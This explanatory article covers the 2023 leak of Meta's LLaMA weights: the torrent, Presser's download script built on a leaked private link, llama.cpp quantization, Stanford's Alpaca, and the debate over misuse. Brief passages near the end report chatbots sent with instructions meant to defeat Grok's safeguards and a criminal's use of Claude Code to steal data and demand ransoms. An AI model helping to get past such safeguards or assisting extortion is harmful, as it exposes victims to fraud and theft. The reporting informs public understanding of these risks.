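# Hacker News and the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, March 2023

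## What did Meta release, and how did the weights get out?

LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the trained models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the imageboard 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them, and within another ten days programmers were running and retraining LLaMA on their own machines. Some regulars of the forum Hacker News helped spread the models, and its readers argued at length over whether the leak was good.

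Hacker News (HN) is a discussion forum for programmers, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Users submit links, mostly to articles and software projects, and other users vote for the ones they like. The site ranks stories by votes discounted for age, so a story that gathers votes quickly reaches the front page and then sinks, usually within a day or so. Each story has a page of nested comments, also ordered partly by votes. Users with enough points from earlier posts can vote comments down as well as up. A comment near the top of a thread was popular with the people who voted on it, but that doesn't make it the opinion of the site as a whole.

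### Weights and services

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The finished weights hold everything the model has learned. They are expensive to produce. According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied Meta's announcement, training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors (GPUs). But anyone who has the finished weights can copy them like any other file.

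Most people who had tried a language model by early 2023 had used ChatGPT, which runs on computers controlled by its developer, OpenAI. Users send it text and receive text back. According to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream*, this arrangement lets OpenAI control what people build on the model and filter out violent or sexual content. OpenAI can also close an account or swap the model for another. Google and Microsoft likewise kept their newest models behind interfaces, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. By contrast, anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without filters, retrain it for some other purpose and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to switch off their copy.

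### What Meta announced

Meta's blog post *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) presented four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The download files label the 33-billion model "30B", which confused some early users. Meta trained the two larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion.

Those are deliberately large amounts of text for models of that size. Earlier researchers had studied how to get the best model out of a fixed training budget, and recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues were more interested in the cost of running a model after training. Training a small model for longer than recommended can cost more than training a larger one to the same quality, but the small model is cheaper to run. They found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving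 after a trillion tokens. They used only publicly available text. Two thirds of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and two collections of books.

The claim that drew most attention was that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. The paper gives scores for both models on seven common-sense reasoning tests, and the smaller model was ahead on five. Some margins were thin, such as 79.2 against 78.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage. One was wide, at 78.1 against 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The GPT-3 scores came from OpenAI's original paper, so the comparison was with a model nearly three years old, not with ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues also described the 65-billion-parameter model as competitive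 with the best models of the time, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, but reported that it trailed both by a few percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The less prominent claim that the 13-billion-parameter model could run on a single GPU probably mattered as much for what happened next.

Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA and described the release as a step towards democratizing access to the field, but it restricted access to the weights. Anyone could read the code that runs the models, which Meta put on the code-hosting site GitHub. Meta licensed the weights for non-commercial research and granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. According to the instructions in Meta's GitHub repository, *LLaMA*, applicants had to fill in a Google form and wait for an email.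 The email contained a signed link, a web address with a built-in authorization code, which the applicant pasted into a download script.

Meta's servers checked the link but not who was using it. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access. It is not clear how many of the 4,000 had their links by the time of the leak, but one of them sharing the files would have been enough to cause it.

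### A joke from May 2022

Meta had restricted access to a model in nearly the same way a year earlier. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of language models comparable to GPT-3. Anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, but only approved applicants could get the largest, with 175 billion. Meta later described who was eligible for LLaMA in almost the same words it had used for OPT.

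Readers of HN discussed the arrangement when Meta announced it. One just wanted to download the model and mess around with it, and asked why anyone should have to request anything. Another guessed that an academic post served as a proxy for trustworthiness, since people with a reputation to protect would keep a promise not to redistribute the files. A third suggested that Meta was only trying to save bandwidth. Someone replied that if only there were a peer-to-peer way to distribute large files, the result would probably be "a torrent of bits being shared without any issues", a pun on BitTorrent. In that system, people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so the original distributor carries little of the load and there is no central server to shut down.

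Other commenters took the possibility of a leak seriously. One called it inevitable and expected the model to reach criminals and scammers but not the general public. Several discussed how Meta could trace a leaker by marking each copy with very slight changes to a few weights, which would barely affect the output. Replies suggested that a leaker could compare two or three copies to find the marks, hide them by adding random noise, or steal someone else's copy so that the wrong person would be blamed. The person who actually leaked LLaMA could be traced by much simpler means.

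### The torrent

Approvals for LLaMA seem to have started only a day or so before the leak. On the evening of 1 March (all times are UTC), an applicant asked on Meta's GitHub page whether anyone had heard back. By 04:21 on 2 March, another user, who had been approved, complained that the script would not download the weights. About twelve hours later, if Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* has the time right, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan's technology board, in a long-running thread for people who use chatbots for role-play.

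A GitHub user soon proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own project page, beside the link to Meta's application form. The proposal was a pull request, which any user can open and the project's owner can accept or ignore. Its title was "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the application process. The same joke had appeared on HN the previous May, though the user may not have known that.

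Sources disagree about the day the torrent was posted. Analytics India Magazine put the 4chan post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, which is 16:15 UTC. James Vincent's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, in The Verge, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date it to Friday 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, because 16:15 UTC was still Thursday throughout Europe and the Americas. GitHub's timestamp on the pull request, 23:05 UTC on 2 March, more or less settles the question, since it shows that the torrent was already circulating on Thursday. The American reporters most likely used the day on which the link spread widely. Analytics India Magazine is the only source for the exact hour of the post.

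The files were almost certainly genuine. A researcher who had compared the leaked weights with an official copy from Meta told The Verge that they matched. Meta would not discuss the leak's authenticity or origin with The Verge, and it did not deny the leak in its statement to Vice. A spokesperson wrote that the company had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (2023). Vice called the leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

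### llama-dl

The torrent was slow for the first two days. Users on Meta's GitHub page reported stalled downloads, and on 4 March one of them opened a second pull request offering copies on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on HN as sillysaurusx and on GitHub as shawwn, made the weights easy to get. Some years before, he had put together Books3, one of the two book collections Meta used to train LLaMA.

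Presser (2023) told the story in an interview with The Verge, which he later published in full. He had started the torrent, seen that it would take more than 16 hours, and begun looking through the files that had already downloaded. One was a download script that still contained the working personal link Meta had emailed to the leaker, who had evidently included the whole folder in the torrent without removing it. Presser could use the link to download LLaMA directly from Meta's servers at up to 220 megabytes per second. He did not think the leaker worked for Meta, and he assumed the company could identify the person by checking which applicant had received the link.

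Presser then announced the find on Twitter, on the night of Saturday 4 March, US Central time, and published a small script on GitHub called llama-dl, which downloaded all four models through the leaker's link. An early version of the project's description, Presser's *llama-dl* (2023), reports that the full set downloaded in just over 19 minutes. Presser acknowledged there that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but he doubted that Meta would risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing anyone for it.

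Meta closed the link that same night. Presser told The Verge that this happened within two hours of his announcement, but the gap could have been longer. He tweeted from his account, theshawwn, at 10:34 pm and noted the closure at 2:43 am. He may have published the script some time after the tweet, or noticed the closure late.

Presser says he was at a party with friends when the link died, and he went down to the basement to make a replacement. Hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte downloaded from their servers, which can cost thousands of dollars for a popular model. Presser used Cloudflare's R2 storage service, which has no such charge. A later revision of the project page, Presser's second *llama-dl* notice (2023), gives 3:58 am as the time he finished copying the files and pointed the script at the mirror. After that, the script no longer depended on Meta's servers.

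The mirror was slower than Meta's servers but much faster than the torrent. The final page for Presser's *llama-dl* project lists 219 GB of files, which a server in Chicago downloaded in 98 minutes at about 40 megabytes per second. At the 11 megabytes per second that Presser was then getting from the torrent, the same files would have taken around six hours. (The 16 hours he gave in his interview was an earlier estimate, and torrent speeds depend on how many people are sharing.) The total size fits the four models, which have about 117 billion parameters combined. At two bytes each, that is 235 billion bytes, or 219 GB in the binary units computers usually use. To check the copies, Presser pointed a torrent program at his downloaded folder. It began sharing the files immediately, which it would do only if they matched the torrent's.

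Presser's tweet had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the script. The project page linked to an HN thread titled "Facebook LLAMA is being openly distributed via torrents", and Presser added to the page a comment from an HN user who had the largest model running on one rented GPU. Later in March, Meta filed a copyright takedown notice against llama-dl itself.

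Many of the first people to try the weights were disappointed. LLaMA had not been trained to answer questions, so a user had to supply the beginning of a text for it to continue. Presser gave the example of typing "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" instead of asking what the theory of relativity is. He also blamed Meta's sample code, which he thought chose words too randomly and which did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing those settings, he judged the output to be close to GPT-3's, though he based this on a few hours of prompts, many of them about Star Trek, and not on measurement. On 7 March he added a pointer to the improved settings at the top of the llama-dl page.

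## How did a leaked research model come to run on laptops?

In the first week of March, many people who had the LLaMA weights couldn't do much with them. Meta's code ran only on Nvidia GPUs, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) recalled. It stored each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so even the smallest model (7B), with 6.74 billion weights, took up about 13.5 GB. Most consumer graphics cards of the time had 12 GB of memory or less. The largest model took up about 130 GB, so running it required several data-centre GPUs.

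An ordinary processor (CPU) is slower than a GPU, but it can use the computer's main memory, which is usually larger than the GPU's. Someone soon adapted Meta's code to run on a CPU, and readers of the HN thread "Fork of Facebook's LLaMa model to run on CPU" reported their results. One got 0.35 words a second from a laptop, or about three seconds a word. Another waited eight minutes for each token, so a 100-token paragraph would take more than 13 hours. The second laptop probably had too little memory for the weights and had to reread them from disk for every token.

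The output disappointed people too. One reader of the thread called the model useless without instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and good answers. Presser had partly blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which anyone could change. The memory problem and the lack of instruction tuning took more work, but programmers had addressed both by 13 March.

### llama.cpp

On Friday 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook without a separate GPU. He wrote it in plain C and C++, with no other software libraries. In his notes to the first version of *llama.cpp* (2023), he said that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. He had already done the same for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and could reuse much of that code.

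The first version handled only the 7B model, and its output usually began coherently but got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. Gerganov suspected mistakes in the code that splits text into tokens. He also didn't know how much quantizing the model damaged it.

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. Gerganov used four, which can represent only 16 different values, too few to cover a whole model's weights with any precision. His program therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a scale for each block. It stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the program stores a weight of 0.034 as 3 and reads it back as 0.03. A block with larger weights gets a larger scale, so the rounding errors stay roughly in proportion to the weights in the block. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser,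 but only for the other 31 weights in its block.

The memory saving is easy to work out. An early change to the code, *ggml : introduce structs for the q4 data blocks (#356)*, defines a block as one 32-bit scale followed by half a byte for each weight. For 32 weights, that is 4 bytes plus 16 bytes, or 160 bits in all, which comes to 5 bits per weight. The 7B model should then take up 6.74 billion × 5 ÷ 8 = 4.21 billion bytes. Gerganov's first log gives the model size as 4,017.27 MB, in units of 1,048,576 bytes, which is also 4.21 billion bytes. The program set aside another 512 MB for intermediate results, enough for a text of up to 512 tokens. (Later versions stored the scale in 16 bits, which brought the total down to 4.5 bits per weight.)

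The same calculation for all four models gives these sizes:

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits per weight | At 5 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB | 4.2 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26 GB | 8.1 GB |
| 33B (files labelled 30B) | 32.5 billion | 65 GB | 20 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 41 GB |

Gerganov predicted that the 65B model would fit on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory. Two days later, a user had it running on one, according to a terminal log that manniru copied from the original poster (*llama.cpp 65B run*, 2023).

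Gerganov's first log also records a speed of 54.53 milliseconds per token, or about 18 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who was also surprised by such speeds, explained them in a post that Willison (2023) quoted that August. To produce a token for a single user, the processor has to fetch all the weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with each one, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, can do about 200 times as much arithmetic per second as a MacBook with Apple's M2 chip, but it reads memory only about 20 times as fast, at 1,935 GB per second against 100. For one user, the MacBook should therefore be only about 20 times slower.

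Quantization therefore makes a model faster as well as smaller. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second can read 13.5 GB of weights at most 7 times a second, but it can read 4.2 GB more than 23 times.

### A "Stable Diffusion moment"

Willison had the 7B model running on his laptop on the night of Gerganov's release, and the 13B model the next morning. His laptop had 64 GB of memory (*Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, 2023), far more than most, but the 13B model needed only about 8 GB.

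That Saturday Willison published *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). Stable Diffusion is an image generator that its developers released in August 2022 for anyone to run. Willison thought the release had set off a burst of invention, because people could generate pictures on their own machines and programmers could change how the model worked. He had been waiting for a language model that ran on his own hardware, matched GPT-3 and was open enough to tinker with, and had expected to wait a few more years.

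The comparison with Stable Diffusion was right about the pace of what followed, but it fitted the legal position less well, since Stable Diffusion's developers had chosen to release it to everyone and Meta had not done so with LLaMA. Willison pointed out that nobody could legally build a commercial product on LLaMA. Unless Meta relaxed the licence, he expected LLaMA to matter more as proof that local models were feasible than as the model people would keep using. His phrase "GPT-3 class" rested on Meta's benchmark scores for the 13B model at full precision. Two days later, he had still not seen a robust comparison between the full-precision model and the 4-bit version that he and others were running.

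People got llama.cpp working on smaller and smaller machines over the next few days. By 12 March Artem Andreenko had the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. The quantized weights nearly filled that memory, and the program's 512 MB for intermediate results pushed the total over the limit, which probably explains much of the slowness. On 13 March Anish Thite ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later it ran at 1 second per token on a Pixel 5, an older phone, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Better software probably accounts for most of that improvement.

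Installation also got easier. On 12 March a developer called cocktailpeanut released *Dalai* (2023), which installed LLaMA with one command and let people use it through a web page. Dalai combined llama.cpp with the download server behind Presser's llama-dl, so users no longer had to find the leaked weights or know how to convert them.

### Memory mapping

Volunteers soon took on much of the work on llama.cpp. One of them, Justine Tunney (2023), described a change to how the program loaded its weights. Early versions read the file from disk and copied its contents into the program's own memory. The operating system usually keeps a copy of recently read files too, so the weights could take up memory twice. With memory mapping, the program can use the file as if it were already in memory, and the operating system loads each part when the program first uses it. The program needs no copy of its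 own, and the weights are often still in memory when the user restarts it.

This works only if the weights have the same layout on disk as in memory. The larger models came in several files with the numbers interleaved, so Tunney designed a new file format and wrote a script to convert existing files. She reported that LLaMA now loaded 100 times faster and used half as much memory. The first version of the change to reach users, which covered only the 7B model, came from a contributor called Slaren. Tunney described the project's key collaborators on this work as "anonymous people from 4chan", the site where the leak had begun.

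Some users concluded that the 30B model now ran in less than 6 GB of memory. Jeremy Howard (2023), who teaches machine learning, corrected them on 3 April. Tools that report memory use may leave out parts of a mapped file, but the model still has to read all its weights for each token. If the weights don't fit in memory, the computer has to read from the disk again for each token. Tunney advised that the 30B model, at 20 GB, should run comfortably on a PC with 32 GB of memory.

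By 5 April about 19,000 people had starred llama.cpp on GitHub, which is roughly like bookmarking it. It had also been "getting a lot of attention on Hacker News", according to *LLaMA in Julia?*, a post by a programmer who wanted to rewrite it in another language to learn how such models work.

Readers of HN were still discussing llama.cpp's appeal around June. One asked why a program with no connection to Python, the language of most machine-learning software, had become so popular. Many replies were about installation. Python projects tend to depend on particular versions of many other packages, which often conflict, and several readers said they had given up on such projects. Llama.cpp needed little more than a download and one command to compile it. Others thought this comparison was unfair to Python. One had just spent an hour on a failed build of llama.cpp, and another pointed out that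 it only ran finished models, while training one in C++ would take years instead of months.

### Stanford Alpaca

LLaMA had not been tuned to follow instructions, and llama.cpp did not change that. On 13 March a group at Stanford University announced a version of the 7B model that followed instructions.

To tune GPT-3 in this way, OpenAI had paid people to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues got their examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an instruction-following relative of ChatGPT, using a method called Self-Instruct. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. For each request, a script put three of these into a prompt and had the model continue the list until it had 20 tasks, each with an answer. The prompt, which Willison (2023) reproduced, specified varied verbs and kinds of task, with answers under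 100 words. Repeating this produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. Requesting 20 tasks at a time saved a good deal of money, according to Stanford's project page.

The researchers then trained the 7B model further on these examples so that, given an instruction in a fixed format, it would predict a suitable answer. This took three hours on eight A100 GPUs, which cost less than $100 to rent. Training took 24 GPU-hours, compared with about a million for Meta's largest LLaMA model. The Stanford group needed so much less computation because Meta had already trained the underlying model, and the group only had to change how it responded.

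Nobody could yet do this training on an ordinary laptop. It requires keeping several numbers in memory for each weight, which for the 7B model comes to about 112 GB, according to the project page. LoRA, a method that adjusts far fewer numbers, needs about 28 GB, according to the same page.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The result surprised them, and they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. With only 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest lead for either model. The students had also built Alpaca themselves, and they judged single answers, not conversations.

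A preference test like this is a poor measure of accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being true in 1974. The 52,000 examples had probably trained the model to imitate the style of good answers without adding much factual information. The test also used the full model, so it didn't measure how well a 4-bit copy would work on a laptop.

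Some people worried more about cheap imitation than about the model itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought few people realized what a big deal it was to retrain a model so cheaply on another model's answers, according to a discussion titled *Alpaca* on the forum LessWrong. Any company that sells access to a model also provides answers that can be used to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers to develop competing models in this way, but the examples used to train Alpaca had still come from its servers. The result of 90 wins to 89 on everyday writing tasks doesn't settle how close such an imitation can get.

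Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research and ruled out commercial use. They gave three reasons: LLaMA's non-commercial licence, OpenAI's terms, and their own lack of adequate safety measures. They published the examples and the training recipe immediately, but held back the weights and asked Meta for guidance. Later they released only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so only people who already had LLaMA's weights could get Alpaca, by adding the difference to them.

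The public could at first try Alpaca through an online demo, which filtered harmful content with OpenAI's moderation service and added a statistical watermark so that others could detect the model's output. The researchers later took the demo down, citing the cost of hosting it and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said that it had mostly served its purpose. Removing it could do little to restrict the technique, because anyone with the LLaMA weights and about $100 could repeat the training from the published data. The researchers had acknowledged from the start that people who trained their own models could get around the safeguards.

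### Local models since then

Llama.cpp long outlasted the first LLaMA models. Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, around it, and in February 2026 the team joined Hugging Face. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, the software library that most new language models use. They planned to make new models from that library work with llama.cpp almost automatically and to make local models easier for casual users to install. Willison, who credited Gerganov with starting the local-model movement, was optimistic because he thought Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

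Later in 2026, Willison (2026) tried Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers reported that it beat their previous open flagship, which has 397 billion weights, on all the major coding benchmarks. The full version is 55.6 GB. Willison used llama.cpp to run a 16.8 GB quantized version, following a recipe that a user had posted on HN. This version uses just under 5 bits per weight, almost the same as Gerganov's first release, so most of the improvement since 2023 has come from the models. By November, Willison was running a newer model of the same size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop.

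Small computers have gained even more. In January 2026 HN readers discussed *A 30B Qwen model walks into a Raspberry Pi*, submitted by dataminer. One reader looked up what the headline meant by "real time" and quoted the figure, 8.03 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory. That is about 80 times as fast as Andreenko's run in March 2023, with a model more than four times as large. The newer Pi helped, and so did the model's design, which uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token. The weights averaged 2.7 bits each, and the model kept about 94% of its full-precision quality by the developers' measure.

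Local models can still be awkward to use, especially as coding agents, which do programming tasks over many steps. Gerganov wrote in March 2026 that most of the problems came from the software around the model, such as the code that formats the prompt. Different groups develop the various parts, and he thought it very likely that any given setup was still "broken in some subtle way". In June, he described his own setup in an HN thread on an article called "Running local models is good now". He used a coding agent with nearly everything stripped out and a short set of instructions to match his style (quoted in Willison, 2026).

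## Was the leak a gift or a danger, and who argued what?

HN readers were interested in running language models on their own hardware before LLaMA leaked. *Weekly Hacker News for the 7 days ending 2023-02-25* (2023), a list of the site's 20 highest-rated stories that week, includes "Running large language models like ChatGPT on a single GPU". Meta's announcement of LLaMA isn't on the list, but it came out that Friday and had little more than a day to collect votes.

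At least two HN comments about how well the leaked model worked reached other sites. On 5 March Presser copied one, from a reader called MacsHeadroom, to his llama-dl page. MacsHeadroom was running the 65B model on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, rented for $1.50 an hour. At 8 bits per weight the model takes up about 65 GB, so it just fits. Presser thought a model like this usually needed eight such cards, which would have cost about $16 an hour at the price he gave. MacsHeadroom had used the model to translate, write poems, tell jokes and write code, and judged the output at least as good as GPT-3's. Analytics India Magazine reported the other comment, from WithinReason, who had asked the model about the meaning of life.

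These reports mattered to the argument because a useless model would have been neither a gift nor a danger. But two comments aren't enough to tell how opinion divided in the HN threads on the announcement and the torrent. The arguments below come from people who made them elsewhere, including Presser, an HN regular.

### Presser's defence of the leak

Presser wanted individuals to be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He had helped start EleutherAI, a group that trained open language models, and knew how hard it was for outsiders to build their own. He told The Verge that most of the group's members had all the free time they wanted, yet still needed several months just to organize the training data.

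He also wanted a model on his own computer to read his email and tell him what needed attention, and to phone the doctor's office or AT&T's billing department for him. Later, he thought, every child could have an expert personal teacher. He expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least 10 to 1, "if not a hundred or a thousand". He based these figures on a comparison with the telephone, radio and the internet, not on a calculation. Criminals use all three, but few people would give them up.

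Presser thought the model could be misused. If it could phone the doctor, it could also phone grandmothers and trick them into revealing their bank details. He mentioned Kitboga, an entertainer who keeps telephone scammers talking so that they have less time for real victims. This works because a human scammer has limited hours, but a program could make calls all day, every day.

Presser still thought such crimes unlikely, because using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which he thought criminals tend to lack. This is the weakest part of his case, because he was helping to reduce the need for all three. His script saved people the wait for the torrent, and his improved settings spared them working out why the output was poor. He predicted that within a year or two a private model would be as polished as ChatGPT. Llama.cpp came out four days after the interview,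 and Alpaca three days after that. Alpaca was much less polished than ChatGPT, but it followed instructions and was cheap to reproduce, so any protection the public got from criminals' lack of skill was weakening faster than Presser expected.

Presser also pointed to GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released it that November. Presser wrote that by 2023 no one really cared about GPT-2 any more, and that it "certainly didn't cause wide-scale societal harm". He doubted that LLaMA would either. The Decoder also drew the connection to GPT-2, noting that LLaMA had leaked almost exactly four years after OpenAI's warnings.

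The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that people can raise the alarm too early, but poor evidence about LLaMA, whose largest version had more than 40 times as many parameters and wrote far better. According to The Verge, some people who were relaxed about the leak made a better argument, that similarly complex models were already public and had done no significant harm. Meta had let anyone download a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, and in July 2022 an international research project called BigScience had released BLOOM, with 176 billion, so Presser was wrong to tell The Verge that the largest public language model so far had 20 billion. The argument still has a gap, since BLOOM was so large that hardly anyone could run it at home, while LLaMA was attractive because its smaller versions were both good and easy to run.

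Presser conceded that the argument from past safety would not hold forever. People worried about AI often asked him whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, and he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He thought models like this might become dangerous within the following ten years. His claim was therefore about LLaMA, and he left open whether people should do the same with a much stronger model.

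Presser's last argument was that his opinion hardly mattered, because the torrent would stay available and determined people would get the weights anyway. This is a fair defence against the charge that he caused the leak. But he also said he was gratified that thousands of people had probably got LLaMA through his script, and some of them would presumably not have bothered with the torrent. If he deserves credit for what those people did with the model, he also shares responsibility for any harm they did with it.

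### The form, the monopoly and the next release

It was unclear how much protection Meta's application form had ever given. In a discussion of Vice's report on Slashdot, another forum for technical readers, one commenter argued that the people now avoiding the form were the ones who would have lied on it. The commenter still thought the form had a purpose, because it meant Meta had not approved whatever those people went on to do.

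This is probably right about a determined fraudster, who could invent a research project or borrow an academic's email address. It is less convincing about everyone else. Meta approved far fewer requests than it received, so the form kept most people out, at least for a while. Nobody knows how many of them meant harm, but most were surely just curious.

Others defended open models as a check on large companies. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer who had compared the leaked weights with Meta's official copy, told The Verge that open systems were "a net good" because they prevented a monopoly in which only OpenAI and a few others could offer complex models. Defenders also argued that outsiders find faults a company's own staff miss. According to Fortune, advocates of open research expected the leak to pressure developers to establish safeguards.

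Their opponents replied that testing in public becomes riskier as the models improve, and that institutions with controlled access are better placed to study the dangers. The two positions are closer than they look, because Meta's original arrangement already let thousands of outsiders look for faults in LLaMA. The leak therefore added little to the argument from research except more testers. It strengthened the argument from monopoly much more, because Meta could no longer withdraw access to LLaMA as it could have under the original arrangement.

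Stella Biderman, director of EleutherAI, which gave its models away, thought the leak could make it harder for others to do the same. She told The Verge that relations between researchers and the public become more adversarial if people don't respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits. A company choosing between limited access and none might choose none next time. On this view, the leak could harm open research even if nobody misused LLaMA.

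### Spam, scams and hate speech

After the news broke, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." (Phishing is tricking people into giving away passwords or money, usually by email.) He called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also thought the leak made misuse more likely.

The important word in Ladish's forecast is "personalized". Spammers traditionally send nearly the same message to many people because writing to each one separately takes too long. The repetition makes the messages easier for filters to recognize and for recipients to ignore. A fraudster who writes to people individually can mention a victim's employer or a recent purchase, but reaches far fewer people. A language model removes most of the writing time. At the 18 tokens a second that Gerganov recorded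 on his MacBook, a 200-token email takes about 11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 emails a day. The fraudster still has to research the victims, get past the filters and collect the money.

Willison was enthusiastic about local models but made a longer list of ways to misuse them. He named spam, automated romance scams, trolling and hate speech, fake news and disinformation, and automated radicalization, which he said he worried about a lot. He was not worried about a model on his laptop breaking free and taking over the world. He argued in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023) that the technology is "not going to be un-invented", so the priority should be finding the most constructive uses for it. This was sensible advice for people who already had the weights, but it has no bearing on whether Meta should have shared them as it did or whether a company should release the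 next model.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubted the danger. In a blog post that The Verge quoted, they observed that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, yet "there don't seem to be any documented cases". They were writing mainly about disinformation, and argued that getting people to see and believe false stories is harder than producing them, and that a language model helps much less with the harder task.

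Their observation is a weaker answer to Ladish and Willison than it sounds. They wrote within days of the leak, so they were describing the record of earlier models. They also didn't count students cheating with ChatGPT, websites overrun by AI spam or news articles full of AI errors, because the people responsible did not intend harm, yet spam is the first item on Willison's list. Predictions of a flood of junk and of few deliberate attacks could therefore both be right.

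A public example of LLaMA producing hateful text soon appeared. A programmer named Ortega connected the model to a chatbot on Discord, a group-chat service. Users nicknamed it BasedGPT and prompted it to produce hate speech, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, this would have happened without the leak. BasedGPT is a fair example of what an unfiltered model will write when asked, and of how little an approval process controls once the applicant has the files. Because its users asked for the hate speech, it is poor evidence about harm to people who didn't want to see it.

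### What criminals have used since

Ladish was right about what language models would be able to do. In a 2024 experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. For one group, an AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote the emails without human help. In that group 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI and the experts may not be equally effective, but the gap between either group and ordinary spam is far too large to be chance. The researchers used models that OpenAI and Anthropic offer only as services, so keeping the weights private had not prevented those models from writing effective phishing emails.

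Criminals have used both open-weight models and models that companies run as a service. In July 2023, four months after the leak, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on a criminal forum for writing fraudulent emails. The seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released in 2021. In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer chatbots sold under the same name. One sent requests to Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs as a service, along with instructions meant to defeat Grok's safeguards. The other appeared to use Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

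These cases suggest that fraudsters did not need LLaMA in particular. GPT-J was about the size of the smallest LLaMA model, and anyone had been able to download it legally for almost two years. LLaMA may still have been better for fraud, and some criminals may have used it without anyone finding out. A phishing email carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, and a model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider. Even an investigator who found LLaMA on a criminal's laptop would struggle to tell whether the files came from the leak or from an approved researcher, because the two copies are identical.

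This difficulty weakens both sides' evidence. A lack of documented cases is consistent with LLaMA having done no harm, or a moderate amount that nobody traced. But it is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, since widespread fraud that depended on LLaMA should have left at least a few identifiable cases.

Services do have an advantage over downloaded models once a crime is under way, because the company running the service can ban the criminal's accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Anthropic noticed too late to protect those organizations, but it banned the accounts and described the methods so that others could look out for them.

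### The senators' letter

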